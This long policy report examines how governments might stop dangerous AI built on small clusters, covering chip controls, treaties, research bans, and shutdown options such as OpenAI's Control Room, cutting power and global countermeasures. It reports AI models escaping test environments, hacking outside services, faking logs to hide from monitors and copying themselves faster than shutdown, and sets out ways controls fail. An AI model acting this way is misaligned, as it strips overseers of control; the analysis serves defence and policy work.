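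Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Anyone selling them abroad would need a license identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the license if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations and that any written off as broken no longer worked.

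They would also update the chips' firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. A chip could exchange signals with several trusted servers and work out its rough location from the delays. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometers of it. The firmware could also shut the chip down unless it regularly received a new digital signature from its supplier, much as Apple lets people disable a stolen iPhone. And it could let the chip connect only to others on an approved list, which would stop anyone from assembling a large cluster without permission.

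Location checks mainly help against smuggling. They are accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify the country but not the building, and they don't show what the chip is doing. A government that hid a cluster at home, using chips it had bought legally, would pass these checks. Remote authorization is more useful against hidden clusters, because a cluster cut off from outside networks would eventually stop working. But it would let whoever issues the signatures shut down other countries' data centers, and few governments would give a rival that power.

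Limits on linking chips are the most direct way to prevent a secret cluster of a thousand chips. However, a developer could try to get around them with DiLoCo or a similar distributed training method, using 60 permitted groups of 16 chips instead of one cluster of 960.

Owners also have a strong incentive to break such limits. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast some of its gaming GPUs could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one model, and by May 2022 miners had a way around the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect firmware to be perfectly secure. They see it as a supplement to export controls, meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

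### What Congress is about to require

American law doesn't yet require any of these firmware controls, but Congress is close to passing a bill on chip locations. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year and a choice of mechanisms, including periodic audits. She objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can remove the evidence first.

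The committee acted a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law soon.

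One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The United States still allows some sales of the H200, a chip from the previous generation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their compute shortage in the short term.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster had earlier told Reuters he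 also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several ways of checking a chip's location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that only signal timing and physical inspection met all their criteria, and that timing was more cost-effective in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. The researchers expect signal timing to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it.

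The act would not cover chips inside the United States or chips made by China. It would also do little about chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. China has no reason to help enforce it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the Chinese government's objections to the bills.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

The best estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and news reports alone allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted. The cases range from a college student with six older chips to an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers.

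Nobody knows how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's researchers guessed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Their separate estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales, was only somewhat higher. Selling these chips is legal in China, so some dealers advertise openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. Their stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the sellers may have exaggerated.

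Customs data also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Better enforcement could still make a big difference to the largest Chinese developers, who need hundreds of thousands of chips, but it would matter much less to a project that needs 960. The middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would fill about 690 clusters of that size. If enforcement had stopped 95% of the smuggling, the remaining chips would still have filled 34 clusters. Informants might do more to expose a small buyer than location checks would. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

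### The MIRI draft agreement

Export controls don't restrict the biggest owners of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would cover everyone. The draft treaty, written at MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

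Members would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues would also limit each training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
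| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

The cluster limit is meant to support the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming low-precision arithmetic and efficient use of the chips. At the slower rate used for the training runs earlier in this report, the times would be about 19 days and five years. Either way, an undeclared cluster of this size could finish a small run within weeks but would need years for a banned one.

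The limits are less reassuring if dangerous AI needs as little compute as the brain estimates suggest. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the central estimate for human-level AI using a mature method. A training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, Byrnes's guess, would take 16 H100s about two weeks. It would be illegal without approval, but inspectors would have no right to monitor the cluster. Scher and colleagues say that different approaches to AI would probably need far less compute, and that "the agreement would not be robust to their success".

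The treaty's rules are meant to stop owners from combining small clusters. Networked chips that work together count as one cluster, and the limit also applies to their total memory, which for 16 H100s is 1,280 gigabytes. Training often takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so this is enough for a model of roughly 80 billion weights, slightly bigger than Covenant-72B. Scattered clusters just under the limit could therefore train a fairly large model together, though this would break the treaty.

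Enforcement would be hardest for small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, aren't sure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The text gives members 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate in an appendix that registering the smallest ones would continue into the second year. Members could conduct at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. Each would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The coalition would then have to depend on spies and whistleblowers.

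### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of F FLOP will allow as much capability as a limit of F × gᵗ would today. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. After three years at the lower rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. At the higher rate, it would match a run of 10²⁷, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4.

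To keep the limit equally strict, the coalition would have to reduce it by the same factor every year. The table shows how the 16-chip limit would shrink, assuming that a high-end gaming GPU is about a fifth as fast as an H100.

| Efficiency gain per year | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it covers one gaming GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 H100s | 4 | 2 | 6.3 years |
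| 3-fold | 5.3 H100s | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 H100s | 0.16 | 0.016 | 1.9 years |

The stricter limit would first affect university departments, hospitals and start-ups that own a single server. They would have to move it to a supervised building and use it remotely, which is inconvenient but resembles renting from a cloud company. The limit would then affect people with one powerful workstation, and finally people who play video games. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable".

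Cheaper chips would bring more people over the limit even if the limit stayed the same. At the recent rate of improvement, 16 H100-equivalents would fall in price from $500,000 to about $68,000 in five years. The treaty would therefore also ban research on better AI chips.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls could delay a secret project. Cutting the compute it can gather by a factor of k delays it by ln k / ln g years. Forcing hidden projects down from 960 chips to 16, a 60-fold reduction, would delay them by 3.7 years at threefold annual progress (g = 3) and by 1.8 years at tenfold. The shorter delay is about as long as the coalition would need to register the smallest clusters.

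Relatively few companies would have to cooperate to control new chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Existing chips would be harder to control because every government that hosts them would have to help find them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that firmware able to withstand tampering by a state might take two to five years to develop. Owners of existing chips could also refuse the update.

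### Banning research

Chip limits would last much longer if efficiency improved more slowly. If the annual gain fell to 20%, the 16-chip limit would take 24 years to shrink to one gaming GPU. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware.

The proposed treaty would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as distributed training that lets developers avoid monitored facilities. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. They could still work on AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, if the work didn't advance general capabilities.

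Byrnes expects the dangerous method to come from small experiments on ordinary hardware, the kind of work that would be hardest to detect under a ban on dangerous research. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers could pursue a new approach without attracting attention. Researchers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. An idea for training a medical model more efficiently could work just as well on a general one, and its author may not know this until somebody tries.

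AI systems that do research would make the ban even harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for new training runs, but it is much harder to tell whether an existing AI is helping a customer with ordinary programming or designing a better training method. Inspectors also couldn't watch everyone who runs a model with public weights. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing AI wasn't obviously good enough at research for these problems to matter much, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

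### Secrecy orders and the hydrogen bomb

American law already offers several ways to keep ideas secret. One, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets government agencies order patent applicants not to disclose or even use their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. But the process starts with a patent application, and AI researchers often publish papers and code without applying for a patent.

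Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A similar rule for AI would cover a student's idea for a better learning algorithm, but the student would have to recognize what the idea could do before knowing to keep it secret.

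The government tested the nuclear rule in 1979, when it sued to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but about six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case and the magazine published the article, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

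The injunction delayed one article by about half a year. The secret had already been kept from the public for decades, but the other nuclear powers had worked it out for themselves. American scientists found the key idea in 1951, and Soviet scientists had an equivalent by about 1954. Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968.

Cryptography is a clearer example of independent rediscovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented essentially the same method in 1977 without knowing about his work. The method became the basis of much of internet security.

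In both cases, secrecy kept the idea from capable rivals for three or four years. These examples may understate how well secrecy works, since nobody can count the secrets that outsiders never rediscovered. On the other hand, thousands of people now work on making AI more efficient, far more than worked on cryptography outside governments in the 1970s.

### Does know-how spread slowly?

Knowing the main idea behind a weapon may not be enough to build it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb designers rely on judgment they can't fully write down. New designers learn it by working with experienced ones. If everyone stopped designing bombs, some of that knowledge could be lost, and a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

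The Soviet Union's experience gives this argument some support. Soviet spies supplied detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet Union took about four years after the war to test a copy, while the Manhattan Project took about three to develop and test the original. But the Soviet Union spent much of those four years producing plutonium, so the delay doesn't show how long it takes to acquire the know-how.

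People who train large models also rely on experience, for example to recognize when a run is about to fail or when data will do more harm than good. But they can practice much faster than bomb designers, because a beginner can run a small experiment, see the result within an hour and try again. Code also records many practical decisions that papers leave out, and Marin, the open project, publishes its training process as it goes. AI assistants that draw on such records can help newcomers find mistakes, and one assistant can help many people at once. Tacit knowledge therefore seems a weaker barrier in AI than in nuclear weapons, though there would be no public records of a completely new method.

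The gap between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how fast capabilities spread now. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This gap shows how quickly a well-funded company can catch up on benchmarks, and the company may have learned from the closed models' output or used a different method. An isolated group would probably take longer.

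These examples suggest that leading companies might gain months if they kept their methods secret but released their models. A secret that capable rivals had to rediscover on their own might last a few years. Either delay would require cooperation from employers, conference organizers and code-hosting websites in every country with strong AI researchers, and one published paper could end it everywhere.

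### Controlling the people

States can also try to influence researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and several million have basic technical knowledge. Interviewing a few hundred people regularly is practical, but the person who finds a method that needs little compute might not be one of them.

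Paying scientists to do something else is the least objectionable approach. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills. In 1994 they and Russia opened the International Science and Technology Center, which paid for peaceful research. A 1992 American law also offered visas to up to 750 former Soviet scientists. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and those who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

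AI researchers would be harder to buy out. The Soviet scientists had lost their income, whereas companies compete to hire AI researchers. Still, a few hundred generous salaries would cost much less than a gigawatt data center, so governments that wanted to end such research could afford them.

Travel limits can drive away the people they are meant to control. Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The American government kept him from leaving for five years and then deported him to China, where he led the missile program. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against repeating this mistake. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that expelling them would send their skills abroad. But they also worry that an adversary might press a visiting researcher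 for secrets before letting them leave.

Criminal penalties work best against people who have something to lose and live within reach of the police. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey a ban, and they are probably right about employees of large companies. It would be much harder to prosecute a researcher whose own government wanted the work to continue. Abdul Qadeer Khan was already running Pakistan's enrichment program in 1983, when a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information about centrifuges. A higher court later overturned the verdict.

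Suppose researchers working at the current pace would take 15 years to find a brain-like method, the middle of Byrnes's range, and that progress is proportional to the number of people looking. If half of them stopped, the discovery would be delayed by 15 years, and if a tenth stopped, by less than two. AI systems that could do the same research would shorten both delays. Once the method was public, a handful of competent engineers might be enough to use it, and controls on researchers would add very little delay.

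### The killing of Iran's nuclear scientists

Some states have gone beyond arresting scientists to killing them. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four scientists linked to Iran's nuclear program, and Iran and many outside observers blamed Israel. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons, was killed in November 2020. Israel killed more than a dozen other scientists during the war of June 2025.

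It is hard to tell how much the killings slowed the program, because Iran was also dealing with sabotage, sanctions and negotiations. They may have deprived it of experienced managers and frightened off recruits, but they didn't stop it from enriching more uranium to higher levels. Fereydoon Abbasi, a scientist who survived an attack in 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy agency the next year. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required more enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. Lawmakers were already considering the bill, so the killing may only have sped it up. Within five months Iran was enriching uranium to 60% for the first time.

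International human rights law generally forbids governments from killing people outside armed conflict unless strictly necessary to prevent an imminent threat to life. Killing a scientist because their work might contribute to a weapon years later doesn't meet that standard. During a war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and many lawyers doubt that laboratory research counts.

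The moral case for killing AI researchers is even weaker. Someone looking for a more efficient learning algorithm may be breaking no law and may not know that the work is dangerous. Killing that person also wouldn't remove the idea from colleagues' notes or computers. Scher and colleagues want researchers to submit to interviews, report accidental discoveries and inform on secret projects, with asylum for those who need it. But researchers would have good reason to hide a discovery if they thought it could get them killed.

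## Can a dangerous system be stopped once it is running?

If chip controls and research bans fail and someone trains a dangerous AI on a thousand chips, others might still be able to stop it while it is running. Their chances depend on how much hardware it needs to do serious harm and whether anyone can switch it off.

### How many copies a small cluster could run

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly fear 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Together they would do as much work as a million copies at human speed, and running them takes a lot of hardware even if training took little compute.

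At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each human-speed copy would need 2.5 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The table extends this to the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range and assumes that training takes as much computing as a brain does in 31 years.

| Speed needed to match a brain (FLOP per second) | Copies per H100 | H100s to train it in 30 days | H100s to run a million copies | Power for a million copies |
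|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 40 | 10 | 25,000 | 35 megawatts |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 960 | 2.5 million | 3.5 gigawatts |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.004 | 96,000 | 250 million | 350 gigawatts |

In every row, the cluster that trained the system can afterward run about 380 copies of it at the speed of a brain. This is because the chips have to work about 380 times that fast to fit 31 years of experience into 30 days of training.

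Because the copies don't sleep, 380 of them would work as many hours as about 1,600 full-time employees. That is enough to staff a large laboratory, but far fewer than a million researchers. On the central estimate, the builder would need 2.5 million H100s to match a million researchers, and Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Other governments would probably notice somebody trying to buy 2.5 million.

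A system built like today's LLMs would face a much weaker bottleneck. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so an H100 could in theory generate about 2,800 tokens a second with a model the size of Covenant-72B. If each copy wrote 20 tokens a second, one chip could run about 140 copies, and the 460 chips that could have trained the model in a month could run about 64,000. Limited memory would reduce these numbers, perhaps severalfold, but the builder would still have thousands of copies.

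The chips also don't have to be in one place. Chips used for training exchange data constantly, but copies of a trained system can run separately and exchange only occasional messages. A builder could therefore rent a few hundred chips from each of many cloud companies. Those companies might notice something odd, but a rival wouldn't necessarily have a large building to threaten.

### When the bottleneck disappears

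Limited hardware won't hold back a dangerous AI system if a few copies are enough to get around the limit. A few hundred copies, doing research without rest, might find a way to run on less compute or break into other people's data centers. In the British government's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to a simulated company network used about $50 of compute.

Better algorithms could also remove the bottleneck. The original 960 chips could run a million copies if the computing needed per copy fell about 2,600-fold from the central estimate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone bring a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, the reduction would take about seven years. At 13-fold a year, the rate at which total prices have fallen, it would take about three.

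The most important threshold may be the point at which a copy can run on a gaming GPU. A GPU a fifth as fast as an H100 could run one human-speed copy that needed 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, if it had enough memory. That requirement is below Carlsmith's central estimate but within the range he considered plausible, and Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be at least this efficient. Such a system could run in millions of homes without renting computers from a cloud company.

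### Systems that nobody owns

As long as a builder controls a system, other people can try to make the builder turn it off. A court can issue an order, and a rival state can threaten sanctions or sabotage. This is compellence, or pressuring someone to act, and it has its usual difficulties, but the builder is at least able to comply.

The builder of an escaped system may want to stop it but be unable to. For this reason, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, separates loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns. In cases of misuse or breakdown, the system has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. Threatening the former owner of an escaped system may even do harm, because it gives other developers a reason to hide the escape of their own systems.

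It isn't clear how anyone would threaten the system itself. An AI might meet Abecassis's seventh condition for deterrence, that the target responds to what it could gain or lose. But an escaped AI has no ports or bank reserves to threaten, and it may lose almost nothing when somebody deletes one of its copies. A credible plan to delete every copy would be a more serious threat, but it would also give the system a reason to spread before anyone was ready to carry it out. Nobody knows what such an AI would want, so it is hard to say whether it would accept a bargain.

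*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic escapes into those where people could regain control at extreme cost and those where they couldn't regain it at all. How much hardware the system needs could determine which kind an escape is.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flawed software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about, though the immediate damage was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models hacked four other services.

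Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In a more serious attack, a government might blame another country. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who was behind the attack before they could agree on an international response.

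OpenAI tightened its rules in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company would immediately halt any process that set off a security alert unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one involved.

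OpenAI has since built a central system for halting jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system tracks all the research jobs that run a model and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default.

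This is a big improvement on two and a half hours. The weights of a model the size of Covenant-72B take up 144 gigabytes. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, an intruder could copy less than a third of the file in 35 seconds, but could make 78 full copies in two and a half hours. The September model only contacted a chatbot, and a monitoring system should notice such a large transfer, but a few hours could still matter a lot. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or the monitoring software has decided to stop the job, and in September it took up to 15 minutes to raise the alert.

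Control Room works because every job needs permission from OpenAI's own software. In both incidents, the models apparently kept running on hardware OpenAI controlled while they accessed other people's systems, so the company could still stop them. Control Room could not stop a stolen copy of the weights running on someone else's chips, because that copy would not need OpenAI's permission to run.

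If an escaped system spread to a thousand companies' computers, each company would have to find and remove its copy. Any copy that was missed could spread again, as TrickBot did after Microsoft disabled 94% of its control servers. The companies would also be in different countries, and some wouldn't respond when contacted. A secret project with a thousand chips in one building is easier to stop in this respect, provided its builder wants to stop it and has installed a reliable off switch.

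### Cutting the power

Colgan, a political scientist, and his coauthors concluded that American authorities could not quickly cut the electricity to stop a dangerous AI system while staying within the law, though many people assume this would be possible as a last resort. They rank cutting power last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
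|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from the network and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been hacked |
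| Order others to cut its network links | Internet and data center companies | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection may be enough |
| Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI moves abroad |

OpenAI's Control Room belongs in the third row. The earlier steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI has compromised the systems used to control it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent. An AI that could deceive or threaten the people in charge might try to cause all of them at once.

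They think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. In a milder case, the operator could turn the system off. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

In one scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't help because the license gave it no control over the modified model or the hardware.

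Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which a power-shutdown order could fail. For example, officials may not be able to find the hardware, or the data center may have its own backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials also face several legal and institutional uncertainties. Authorities already rely on data centers' backup power. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their generators so that residents would have more grid power for air conditioning.

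MAIM's escalation ladder includes a threat to attack the power plants that supply a data center, which backup power also weakens. Generators eventually run out of fuel, so a long blackout might still work if nobody could deliver more. But a cluster that draws 1.4 megawatts could run on a single large diesel generator. And if officials knew only which district the cluster was in, they would have to cut power to everyone else there too.

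According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), American electricity rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because something inside it threatens people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere before a judge rules. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision.

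A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose each copy of an escaped AI sets up one new copy every ten days. If the authorities shut down each copy after an average of five days, each produces an average of half a successor, and the AI will eventually die out. If they take 30 days, each produces three, and after five rounds one copy has become 243. The authorities need to shut down copies faster than the AI makes them, and a system that needs little hardware can probably copy itself faster because more machines can run it.

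Colgan and colleagues accept this limit. They say pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, and that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They also point out that sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than sites able to produce one.

### Global measures against an escaped AI

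If an AI had already spread around the world, cutting power to one building would achieve little. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses, which Vermeer chose because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He left out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, although he thinks these would probably be critical to an overall strategy.

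The first response is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics and power lines over a wide area. But a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and data centers may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage the pulses would do without trying the attack.

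He estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. The explosions might wreck power grids and communications that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. An AI with backup copies or shielded machines might recover sooner than its enemies.

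The second response is to shut down the internet so that the AI can't spread or coordinate its copies. This would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and military communications. Governments could try to stop the largest network companies from directing traffic, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Governments could also shut down the central servers of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run those servers are American. Most lookups would fail about a day after the servers shut down, but a capable AI could store the addresses and do without the directory.

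Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be even harder. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the remaining copies without using the internet. Copies that could work alone would keep operating. A shutdown would be most effective against an AI whose copies depend on one another, and least effective against a single capable system on a disconnected cluster.

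The third response is to send other AI systems after the escaped one. Vermeer considers two versions. One, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the escaped AI needs. The other, hunter/killer AI, would find the escaped AI's copies and delete them.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two responses, but they don't exist yet and could themselves get out of control. To defeat an escaped AI, a hunter might need as much independence as its target, and restrictions that kept the hunter obedient might make it lose. Digital vermin would have a similar problem, because their makers might want an off switch for cleaning up afterward, and the escaped AI could find and use it.

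The defenders would have a clear advantage because they could use whole data centers openly, while the escaped AI would have to steal or rent what it could. The size of this advantage depends on how much compute each copy of the AI needs to run. If the AI obtained 0.1% of a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents, it could run about 12,000 copies at Carlsmith's central estimate, or 1.2 million at his lowest plausible figure.

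Vermeer suggests that governments could combine these measures, for example by using AI hunters first and then restricting the internet to stop any survivors from spreading, but he doubts that even a combination would be enough. He considers only what the United States could do alone and in a hurry. He thinks that if governments planned together before an escape, they could coordinate faster and more local responses that did less damage to everyone else.

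## Can agreements and resilience do what threats cannot?

Governments could also reach an agreement before anyone builds a dangerous AI, or prepare their societies to withstand one. Neither approach requires a credible threat against a hidden cluster. But some agreements only work if each side knows where the other's chips are, so training that needs little compute weakens those agreements for much the same reason that it weakens sabotage.

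### Staying vulnerable on purpose

The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article wants states to agree to stay vulnerable to sabotage. They would gather and declare their chips and promise not to fortify their data centers. A state could impose some of these terms alone, for example by threatening to sabotage any large underground data center a rival tried to build. Other terms, such as disclosing what the chips are being used for, would need the rival's consent.

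The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Each could monitor the other because missile defenses need big radars. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

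The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year, was much harder to check. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments learned how big the program was only when scientists defected. An agreement to keep AI in large data centers would start out like the missile treaty but become more like the biological one as dangerous AI needed less hardware.

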